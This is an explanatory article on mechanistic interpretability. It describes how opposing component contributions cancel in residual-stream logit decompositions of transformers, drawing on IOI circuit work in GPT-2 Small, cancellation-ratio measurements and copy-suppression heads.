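# Cancellation between opposing contributions in residual-stream decompositions

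## Contributions, effects and the residual stream

A residual-stream decomposition splits a language model's score for a word into a sum of terms, one for each internal component of the model. Some terms raise the score and others lower it, and cancellation occurs when large terms of both kinds offset each other. This causes problems in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour and how. Researchers mainly measure how much a component matters either by reading its term from the sum or by removing the component and observing the output. When terms cancel, these two measurements can differ greatly.

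### From text to logits

The models are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Most analyses therefore track a logit difference, the logit of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and is measured in nats. A difference of 2 nats makes the right answer about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

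At each token position, the model carries a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model that is the field's usual test model, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers follow, each with an attention sublayer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Each of these components reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something from it, and adds a vector, called its write, back to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is the embedding plus every write so far.

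An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 Small has twelve per layer, or 144 in all. A head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, averages "value" vectors with those weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The layer's write is the sum of the heads' separate writes. Textbook formulas obscure this sum because they stack the results of all the heads and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues recover it by cutting that matrix into one block per head. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, and its write is also a sum, in which each neuron contributes a fixed output vector scaled by its activation.

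After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the stream. Each vocabulary token's logit is then the dot product of the rescaled stream with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix.

### The logit difference as a sum

Call the final stream at the last position $x$, the embedding $e$, the heads' writes $a_i$ and the MLP layers' writes $m_l$. Then

$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l .$$

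Let $u_y$ and $u_{y'}$ be the unembedding vectors of the right and wrong tokens, $\gamma$ the normalization's learned gain (one multiplier per entry), and $\rho$ the root mean square of the entries of $x$. With $d = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the logit difference is

$$\frac{d \cdot e + \sum_i d \cdot a_i + \sum_l d \cdot m_l}{\rho} .$$

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give this form of the formula for models that only divide by $\rho$. GPT-2's layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues note that these steps are the same operations on every input, so an analyst can fold them into the neighbouring weights. Only the division by a scale depends on the input.

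Each term, such as $d \cdot a_i / \rho$, is one component's contribution, and computing it is called direct logit attribution. The method applies the unembedding to a component's write as though nothing came after it, so it leaves out any effect the write has through later components. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that the usual interpretation of this number assumes that a direction written to the stream stays there to the end.

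The sum is exact only if $\rho$ keeps its clean value, the value it had in the unmodified run, because $\rho$ is computed from $x$, and $x$ contains every write. Suppose three components contribute +10, −7 and +1, for a logit difference of 4 (leaving the embedding aside). If the first write is deleted and no other component responds, the remaining terms sum to −6 at the clean value of $\rho$. But the deletion also removes a large vector from the stream, which changes $\rho$. If $\rho$ falls by a fifth, the model's actual logit difference is −6/0.8, or −7.5. The first component's contribution to the clean total is therefore 10, but deleting it lowers the logit difference by 11.5.

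The gap between contribution and effect is plainer when a write points along the final stream. If a component's write equals one tenth of $x$, its contribution is one tenth of the logit difference. Removing it while leaving the other writes unchanged shortens the stream but keeps its direction, so the logits after normalization do not change. *READ* (2026) measures this insensitivity in a video classifier that also computes its score from a normalized residual stream. The part of the readout direction that lay along the stream, to which the score was therefore insensitive, amounted to 32–44% of that direction. Contributions at a fixed scale decompose the logit's value but do not measure how the logit would respond to a change.

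The identity works well as bookkeeping. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, prompts that teach it to sort sentences under arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and compared the sum of the contributions with the model's own output. The mean error was 0.045 nats. On prompts with twelve examples, the logit difference was +0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in the nine layers before those contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. Gao and Gao treat the agreement as a check that they have captured every write, not as evidence that they have found the right mechanism.

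Contributions of opposite sign are common. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), using the same fixed-scale convention, decomposes the logit of a word that the prompt tells the model to avoid. Attention in the last layers contributes negatively to the forbidden word's logit, while the MLPs contribute positively in every late layer. In the three-component example, the net contribution is 4 and the gross contribution, the sum of absolute values, is 18. The net contribution alone cannot distinguish this model from one in which a single component contributes 4 and the others contribute nothing.

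### Taking a component out

Ablation replaces a component's write with another vector. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average write over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its write on a different input. The component's effect is the clean output minus the ablated output, with the rest of the model recomputed, so a positive effect means that the component helped. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) subtracts in this order. Other papers subtract in the opposite order, so readers comparing tables have to check which order each one uses.

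Each choice of replacement has a drawback. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average write as a constant offset. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) also cautions that a vector of zeros is an output that never occurred in training. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes what varies, so the result depends on the choice of reference set. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late MLP layers at the last position and replaced every other head's write there with its average. With averages from general text, the logit difference fell from +1.13 and +0.55 on two kinds of label to roughly −0.8 on both, and keeping a random set of 67 heads did no worse. The test became informative again when the averages came from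 prompts with the same pair of labels.

That experiment replaced about a thousand heads at once. The choice of method may matter much less for small removals. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) removed the components with the largest contributions in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, and the three methods' effects on the same predictions differed by at most seven percentage points.

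Removing one head means zeroing its slice of the output matrix's *input*, because the matrix mixes the heads' results together. Zeroing a slice of the same width in the attention layer's output is a coding error that deletes part of every head's write. Huang found this bug in existing code and measured its effect on GPT-2 Small. The per-head effects from the wrong and right versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

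The choice of output measure also matters, because removing components tends to shrink the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every logit changes. On the released GPT-2, Oskin found that the ratio of the actual change in the target's raw logit to the change predicted from the contributions was negative. A logit difference cancels any shift the two tokens share, but it still grows or shrinks with the normalization scale.

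### Why the two numbers differ

A contribution is measured in one unmodified run and covers only the direct route from a write to the output, while an effect covers every route, including the changes that the ablation causes in later components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks single heads by how much their attributions change between conditions and sums these changes over sets of heads. It does not assume that either number decomposes the result of an intervention, since both the final normalization and the later layers can be nonlinear.

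In the earlier example, the components contribute +10, −7 and +1, which gives an output of 4 if we ignore the scale. If the second component writes −7 regardless of what the first one does, ablating the first changes the output from 4 to −6, an effect of 10, equal to its contribution. If the second component instead reads what the first one writes and opposes it, ablating the first also removes the −7, so the output is 1 and the effect is only 3. The clean run is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the three contributions which case we are in.

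Opposing effects can also cancel if the analyst ablates both sides together. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts with four number pairs labelled A or B by a hidden rule and a fifth pair to label. Interventions on single heads identified eight "writers", which supported the correct label, and six "cancellers", which opposed it. On 500 new prompts, zero-ablating the writers lowered the log-probability difference between the labels by 0.25 nats, and zero-ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating all fourteen heads changed it by 0.00. Testing them only as a group would have suggested that they had no effect on the task, yet ablating just the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%.

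### The standard test case

Much of the evidence on cancellation comes from one task in GPT-2 Small, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues analysed in 2022. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of the prompts.

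Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the output. They replaced a head's write with its write on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, held all other heads at their clean values, let the MLP layers recompute, and recorded the change in the logit difference. This change is close to a contribution, but it is relative to a baseline and includes the MLP layers' response. Five heads stood out, three positive and two negative. The table lists them with the other groups used in later sections. L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero.

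| Group | Heads | Role on the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little in the intact model; as a group, take over when the name movers are gone |

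The name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of their output was flipped. These two are negative heads, meaning that their main direct contribution lowers the logits of particular tokens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later showed that one of them, L10H7, does this across ordinary text, lowering the logits of tokens that earlier components predict and that already appear in the context. The backup group is more loosely defined. Wang and colleagues took the eight heads outside the other groups that passed a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed, and called the choice arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name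 movers, and L9H7 writes against the right answer.

The S-inhibition heads show that a head can have a large effect without a large direct contribution, even when there is no cancellation. They are not among the five heads with a large direct influence on the model's output. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those they produce on sentences where the two names' roles are exchanged, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The S-inhibition heads act by changing the name movers' queries, an indirect effect that direct logit attribution does not count.

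The name movers have the largest positive direct influence on the answer, but ablating all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation with their own prompts and saw a shift of 0.28 from 2.57, about 11%. Later heads made up most of the loss, a response called self-repair. Some of the self-repair could come from negative heads that were already cancelling the name movers' writes and then had less to cancel, and some from backup heads that had contributed little before the ablation. The contributions measured without ablation and the small joint effect are compatible with any mixture of the two. For any head, the question is when its contribution and its effect disagree because something else cancels its write.

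## Measuring how much of a decomposition cancels

An analyst needs to know how much of a decomposition cancels before asking why a head's contribution and its effect disagree. They can measure this with a few sums over the contributions from one unmodified run. The result depends heavily on which contributions are included. In published decompositions, the opposing contributions range from about a tenth of the net to twenty times it.

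### Net, gross and the ratio

The starting point is the list of signed contributions $c_i$ to one output on one prompt, with the normalization scale held at its clean value. The embedding and any bias terms should stand as separate entries, and everything together should add up to the model's own output. The analyst then sums the positive contributions and the sizes of the negative ones separately:

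$$P = \sum_i \max(c_i, 0), \qquad Q = \sum_i \max(-c_i, 0).$$

If the positive contributions sum to $P$ and the negative ones to $-Q$, the net contribution is $P - Q$ and the gross contribution is $P + Q$. The cancellation ratio, $r = Q/(P-Q)$, is the size of the opposing contributions as a multiple of the net. $P$ is then $r + 1$ times the net, and the gross is $2r + 1$ times the net. For example, if $r = 20$ and the net is 2 logits, the components raise the token's logit by 42 and lower it by 40, for a gross of 82. Losing 5% of the positive contributions would be enough to eliminate the net.

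| Case | P | Q | Net | Gross | Q / net | Q / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of +10, −7 and +1 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 1.75 | 0.64 |
| Q is 7 times the net | 8 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Q is 20 times the net | 21 | 20 | 1 | 41 | 20 | 0.95 |

No single ratio works everywhere. $Q/\text{net}$ grows without limit as the net approaches zero and turns negative when the net does. $Q/P$ stays between 0 and 1 as long as the net is positive, but cases of heavy cancellation all fall in a narrow range near 1. Percentages are ambiguous. Oskin gives an example prediction in which 94% of the contribution mass cancels. If that percentage is one minus net over gross, $Q$ is about 8 times the net; if it is $Q/P$, $Q$ is about 16 times the net. Reporting $P$ and $Q$ themselves avoids the problem.

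A small net also makes a poor denominator. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace credit backwards through a model by giving each component its share of a signed total, then splitting that share among the components that fed it, and so on down the layers. When the terms nearly cancel, the shares become very large, and each further step multiplies the error. Chen and colleagues therefore set a floor of 0.8 times the gross on the denominator, which caps the amplification at 1.25 per step. As a result, the shares no longer add up to 100%. At a cancellation ratio of 20, the floor is about 33 times the net, so the shares sum to 3%.

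A sum near zero should also be reported with the gross total (the sum of absolute values) to distinguish contributions that cancel from contributions that are all small. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) scores attention heads in a classifier that labels prompts INJECTION or BENIGN, and interprets a score near zero as opposing influences that offset each other, although a group of heads that contributes almost nothing would also have a sum near zero.

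### Three totals and three counts

Oskin measured cancellation in eighteen models, six trained for the study and twelve from other developers, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Most of the detail concerns a baseline with GPT-2 Small's architecture but no bias terms. Oskin divided this model into 46,080 components, each either one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, meaning one of the 64 entries in the head's averaged value vector. Oskin used 115 predictions in which the model gave its top-ranked token a probability of at least 0.3. For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution to that token's logit and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the net total, the total of the positive contributions alone, or the gross total.

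| 90% of which total | Components needed (median) | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive contributions | 11,974 | 26% |
| Gross | 23,971 | 52% |

The three rows use the same contributions and predictions and differ only in the denominator, but the first and last counts differ by a factor of 452. Oskin prefers the net and concludes that a few dozen components account for the prediction.

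If we add the contributions in order, starting with the most positive, the running total passes 90% of the net after 53 components. It then keeps rising to $P$, the sum of all the positive contributions, and falls back to the net only as the negative terms are added. At the baseline's median ratio, $P$ is 21 times the net, so the 53 components make up about 4% of $P$. They are the largest contributions, but thousands of smaller ones are also positive, and the sum gives no reason to assume that the negative terms cancel only the smaller ones and leave the top 53 unopposed.

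The same reasoning explains a result that looks like a robustness check. Moving the threshold from 90% of the net to 80% or 99% changes the number of components needed by a quarter or less. Oskin attributes this to a long tail of contributions that sum to almost nothing. A simpler explanation is that the running total is still rising steeply at 90%, so reaching 99% takes only a few more components.

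The gap between the counts appears in all twelve outside models. The count against the net runs from 31 components in OPT-125M to 330 in Mistral 7B, and the count against the gross is between 106 and 1,102 times as large. OPT has the smallest gap and is the only one of the twelve that uses ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. Oskin's own ReLU model has a similarly small gap, a factor of 98. The counts alone don't show that ReLU models cancel less, although Oskin takes them as evidence of this. A model in which most neurons are exactly zero needs fewer components to reach 90% of any gross total, whatever its ratio of $Q$ to the net.

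Measured by size rather than count, the opposing contributions $Q$ are 20 times the net at the median on the baseline, and 7 times at the median over the eighteen models. Oskin's abstract gives the second figure as seven times "the mass carrying" the predicted token. That phrase must mean the net, as Oskin's introduction puts it, because the net would be negative if the phrase meant the positive contributions $P$. With $Q$ at 7 times the net, $P$ is 8 times the net, so slightly less than half of the gross opposes the token.

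### What happens when the counted components go

Ablation can test whether the top-ranked components matter more than the thousands below them. Oskin removed the components with the largest contributions at the position of the prediction and reran the model. The median prediction changed once 32 of them were removed, while removing the same number of random components changed at most 5% of predictions. Oskin also looked for the shortest run of top-ranked components whose removal changes each prediction. Such a run existed for only 73% of predictions, with a median length of 13. For the rest, removing the entire set of components that supposedly carries 90% of the prediction did not change it.

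Removing the top 4, 16 and 64 components also lowered the target's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of the removed contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but some of it may come from the final normalization, which inflates whatever positive logit remains after a removal. Oskin warns about this inflation and prefers to measure damage by the margin (the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor), but these percentages use the raw logit.

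Another test compares three ways of ranking components for removal. It measures specificity, the drop in the target's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits.

| Ranking | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| By absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| By activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking scores better than the absolute ranking at every size, which is a good reason to keep the sign when looking for components that support a token. This is not evidence that the negative components have no effect. An absolute ranking includes components that oppose the token as well as those that support it. Removing an opposing component can raise the target's logit, which the measure counts against the ranking, so a component that strongly and specifically suppressed the target would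 score badly.

Oskin also searched for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position is set to zero. The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of 8 components. The 8 largest contributors reproduced only 7% of those predictions, so a large contribution doesn't reliably indicate that a component belongs in such a set. Zeroing makes the test easier because it deletes the opposing contributions along with everything else. When Oskin kept only the top-ranked components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with the rest set to zero, 5% with the rest replaced by average outputs, and 3% with the rest replaced by outputs from other inputs. However, a related search found small sets on a more realistic background, where a linear approximation replaced the rest of each layer. It needed 18 components there, compared with 16 when the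 rest was set to zero.

### Is the opposing mass upkeep?

Some of the opposition is expected by chance. If $m$ contributions were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the gross would typically be about $1.2\sqrt{m}$ times the net. For 46,080 components, that is about 250, far more than the 41 implied by the baseline's ratio. Real contributions are neither independent nor normal, but the calculation shows that a high cancellation ratio is not evidence of a mechanism built to oppose the answer.

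Oskin goes further and argues that the opposing mass is upkeep, which moves information between layers and keeps many concepts organized in one shared vector. On this view, $Q$ contains no rival circuit. Oskin argues this partly by ruling out other explanations. If the other components were preparing for later tokens, removing everything at a position except the counted components should preserve the current prediction and damage later ones. Keeping only the counted components did about a quarter as much damage to the current prediction as keeping a random set of the same size, but the two kinds of set did equal damage to predictions of later tokens, out to 512 positions. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly preparing for later tokens. However, both sets leave out nearly every other component, so the equal damage is weak evidence against such preparation. Promoting rival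 answers does not explain the surplus either, because each rival uses a net set of only a few dozen components in the smaller models and one or two hundred in the larger ones.

A fixed linear map, fitted on some positions and tested on others, predicts 74% of what a typical layer adds to the stream when measured by length, or about 55% when measured by squared length, the usual measure of explained variance. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases. So a good part of what each layer adds is routine. Extending this result to $Q$ is an inference, because the map describes a layer's combined update in all 768 dimensions, while $Q$ collects the separate components' projections onto a single direction.

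For the most direct test, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions per model, in which the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different continuations. If the model predicted token X at one position, a circuit for "not X" should produce unusually strong opposition to X at the other. For comparison, Oskin measured the opposition to another token from the model's top fifty and to a random token.

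| Model | Q/P, losing token | Q/P, top-fifty competitor | Q/P, random token | Rise in loser's logit without its 8 strongest opponents | Same for competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Components oppose the losing token no more than they oppose the winning one. The opposition to the losing token is also spread across components as widely as it would be by chance. It takes 26% of the baseline's components to account for 90% of that opposition, the same share as when Oskin randomly shuffled the signs of the contributions. The losing token's net contribution is still positive on at least 95% of pairs. It loses because the components that support the winning token add three to five logits more than those that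 support the losing one.

This is decent evidence against a large, dedicated "not X" circuit in the typical case, but much weaker evidence about small ones. A whole attention head has 64 channels, or 0.14% of the baseline's components, so a head could suppress a token without noticeably changing how widely the total opposition spreads. Removing eight components can't remove such a head either. The choice of comparison tokens can also hide suppression. Copy-suppression heads such as L10H7, the clearest counterexample to the upkeep reading, lower tokens that earlier components predict. A top-fifty competitor is often such a token, so a head that lowered both it and the loser would leave no difference between them.

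The random token avoids this problem, but its $Q/P$ of about 1 is partly built into the measurement. Oskin subtracts the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from each token's own, so every component's contributions sum to zero over the vocabulary. This makes $P$ and $Q$ equal on average across all tokens, so a random token's $Q/P$ is near 1 regardless of what the model does.

Some of the opposing mass is constant across positions. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and the deviation from that average. The average part accounts for about three quarters of the mass on both sides in the baseline, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. Removing it left the comparisons above almost unchanged. In one other training run of the baseline, however, four channels in an early attention layer wrote large, nearly identical values at every position and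 dominated the sum. The net was negative on 39% of the pairs, and one or two components seemed enough to reach 90% of it. After Oskin subtracted each component's average write, the net was negative on only 3% of the pairs, and reaching 90% took 94 components. $P$ and $Q$ are therefore worth computing both with and without these averages.

Another check is to compare prompts that involve a task with matched prompts that don't. Chen and colleagues compared IOI prompts with prompts in which no name repeats and recorded how often their method credited each component with feeding the task's known heads. Components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier patching experiments had tied to the task were credited 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated. Components in layer 0 received high credit on both kinds of prompt, much as a bias term would. A negative contribution that persists without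 the task may be upkeep, while one that disappears needs another explanation. This check isn't possible for every task, and Chen and colleagues could not run it on their other task, which is to produce a number greater than a given one.

### How the answer depends on what the analyst lists

The first step is to choose which output to decompose. A single token's raw logit includes any shift that a component gives to the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues remove this shift by subtracting the average unembedding vector (centring). A logit difference needs no centring. The table shows an invented model with three components, and its last two columns are calculated from the first three.

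| Component | Right token | Wrong token | Vocabulary average | Right token, centred | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +2 | +1 | +5 | +4 |
| B | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +3 | +6 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| Net | +4 | +3 | −3 | +7 | +1 |
| Q / net | 1.25 | | | 0 | 3 |

In the raw logit, B cancels much of what A and C contribute. Centring removes this cancellation entirely because B shifts every token's logit equally. B also has no effect on the logit difference, but there C becomes the main opposing contribution because it raises the wrong token's logit more than the right one's. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, so a cancellation ratio for a single logit can't be compared with one for a logit difference. For a task with two candidate answers, such as IOI, the logit difference is usually the relevant measure.

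The second choice is how finely to divide the model. Merging components doesn't change the net and can't raise the gross, but it can lower the gross because terms of opposite sign cancel inside the merged unit before absolute values are taken. The ratio for layers is therefore a lower bound on the ratio for the heads and neurons inside them, as long as the net is positive. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gives an example of a coarse division. On prompts where the model avoided the forbidden word, the MLP layers together contributed +9.7 to its logit and attention contributed −1.2, so $Q$ is 0.14 times the net, leaving the embedding aside. On prompts where the model failed, the figures were +12.4 and −0.8, a ratio of 0.07. These figures show which way each type of layer pushes overall, but give almost no information about how much the neurons inside the MLP layers oppose one another.

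If the terms were independent random draws, the gross would be about 15 times the net for GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP layers, and about 250 times the net for the finer division into neurons. We should therefore expect a higher ratio for neurons than for heads even if no part of the model is organized to oppose another.

Attention channels have a further weakness as units. Multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix, and its output matrix by the inverse, leaves the head's write unchanged on every input but changes every channel's contribution. The gross over channels therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Oskin uses channels so that attention and MLP components are of similar size, but also reports the result for whole heads. With whole heads, the number of components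 that reach 90% of the net falls from 53 to 24, and attention's share of them rises from 27% to 45%.

Averaging each component's contribution over prompts before computing $P$ and $Q$ lets its positive and negative values cancel. A head that contributes +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half averages to zero and adds nothing to the gross, although it was among the strongest components on every prompt. Computing $P$ and $Q$ separately for each prompt avoids this. The median of the per-prompt ratios is then a better summary than the mean, because a single prompt with a net near zero can produce a ratio in the thousands.

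A second problem with averaging raw contributions over steps of text generation is that steps with a small final normalization scale get extra weight. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that this scale is about the same for all heads at one step but varies between steps, so it changes the size of the contributions but not their order within a step. Ratios computed within a single step don't depend on the scale.

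The number of components needed to reach 90% of the net also depends on which predictions are selected. In Oskin's models, this number is lower for confident predictions, so a count reported without its confidence threshold is hard to compare with others.

### Cancellation inside a single component's influence

Even a complete list of contributions can miss cancellation that happens along the way to the output. A component's write may raise the output through one later component and lower it through another, and an analysis that gives each component a single total will show only what is left. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the output among paths instead. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to the output. Liu and colleagues move the input in a straight line from a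 baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, multiply the derivatives along the path's connections at each point, and add up the products:

$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{d A^0}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $A^l$ is the activation of the path's unit in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. The contributions of the paths through any one neuron sum to that neuron's total contribution, so the amounts of cancellation at different levels of detail are on the same scale.

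Liu and colleagues applied this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They picked a neuron in the first hidden layer that is often active and usually matters. On images of a 3, it is active but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3". The neuron can affect that score along 16,384 paths through the other two hidden layers, and its net contribution is small because strong contributions cancel, not because all the paths are weak. The positive and negative totals are nearly equal in size, and about as large as when the neuron has a big net contribution, such as a positive one to the score for "9" or a negative one to the score for "8".

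The same split appears one layer later. Some second-layer neurons pass on almost no net influence from this neuron because strong paths cancel, and others because every path is weak. The pattern held when the baseline was changed from black to grey, white or the average image, and the positive and negative totals changed little. Dividing a neuron's influence into paths can raise the gross total but never lower it, for the same reason as dividing layers into neurons, so more opposition at the path level is expected. But the finer division did not have to reveal strong paths, as it did for this neuron.

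The digit network has no residual stream, so a neuron's total there covers all its routes to the output. In a transformer, direct logit attribution covers only a component's direct route. Suppose a head's write adds 3 to a logit directly and causes a later head to subtract 3 from it. Path accounting gives the first head a total of zero, the sum of a direct path of +3 and an indirect path of −3. Direct logit attribution lists +3 for the first head and −3 for the second, so the cancellation appears between the two heads instead of within the first head's total. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* points out that cancellation by later heads can give a head's direct score the opposite sign to its overall causal contribution.

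Liu and colleagues also studied the transformer image classifier ViT-B/16. They sorted paths by whether they went through an attention head or bypassed the heads in each of two chosen blocks. For blocks 1 and 5, the paths through a head in both blocks made a small net contribution, made up of positive and negative parts of similar size, in all four image classes tested. The main patterns among these head pairs also changed sign between images of the same class, so averaging over the class would hide some of the opposition between contributions.

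## Heads that lower the token the model is about to predict

A large negative contribution shows that a component lowered a token's logit on a given prompt, but not what triggers the component or whether lowering that token was a mistake. To find out, an analyst has to establish what the component reads and writes, then check how much of its effect the proposed explanation reproduces. McDougall and colleagues did this for head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, using ordinary web text instead of a single task.

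### Copy suppression in three steps

The right continuation of the prompt "All's fair in love and" is "war", but GPT-2's earlier layers predict "love", which they copy from the prompt. Head L10H7 attends from the last position back to "love" and writes a vector that points against the unembedding vector of "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues call the three steps prior copying, attention and suppression.

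They checked how often the head does this on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They mean-ablated the head and sampled from the 5% of completions where it reduced the loss most. These completions account for half of the head's total benefit. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met one condition for each step:

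- A token from the context was among the ten likeliest predictions at the head's input.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. In one of them, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" continues with "passwords", and the head lowers the model's prediction of a second "Adobe". The sample contains only cases where the head helped, so the 80% doesn't describe the head's behaviour on typical text.

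The tests below examine what a head writes directly to the logits, so they would miss the main effect of a head that acts mostly through later components, like the S-inhibition heads. For L10H7, the direct path matters more. Removing it raised the average loss, about 3.03, by 0.0102, while removing the head's paths through later components raised it by 0.0016.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

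A head's query and key matrices form its QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices form its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. Analysts can study both circuits from the weights alone.

To test the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues assumed that the head attends to a single token and computed

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ the combined value and output matrices, and $W_U$ the unembedding. The result has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column lists what the head adds to all the logits when it attends to that column's token, so the diagonal entry is the head's effect on the attended token itself. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. With a vocabulary of about 50,000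 tokens, chance would give 0.02%.

The formula includes the first MLP layer because, in GPT-2 Small, that layer's output identifies a token better than the raw embedding does. Deleting the raw embedding from the stream after that layer lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". Results were similar on real text. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Often another token was suppressed more, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". An analyst who checks only the exact token will therefore underestimate the suppression.

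The QK test checks whether a prediction in the residual stream draws the head's attention to an earlier copy of the predicted token. McDougall and colleagues used one token's unembedding vector as the query input and another token's first-MLP output as the key input, and computed the match for every pair. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's best match was its own first-MLP output. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that matches identical tokens might also pass this test. They ruled this out by using the first-MLP output as both the query and key inputs, and found that tokens matched themselves much less well.

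The QK result holds less well on real prompts, where the residual stream contains much more than one unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the query input along the relevant token's unembedding vector, the head's attention to that token often fell sharply. Some other part of the input also directs the head's attention, and they do not know what that part represents.

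### How much of the head's effect this explains

The weight tests show what the head can do. To measure how much of its actual effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. The head's write is made up of vectors, one for each token it attends to. The ablation keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that position and replaces the others with averages. From each vector it keeps, it retains only the component along that token's unembedding vector, and only if that component is negative.

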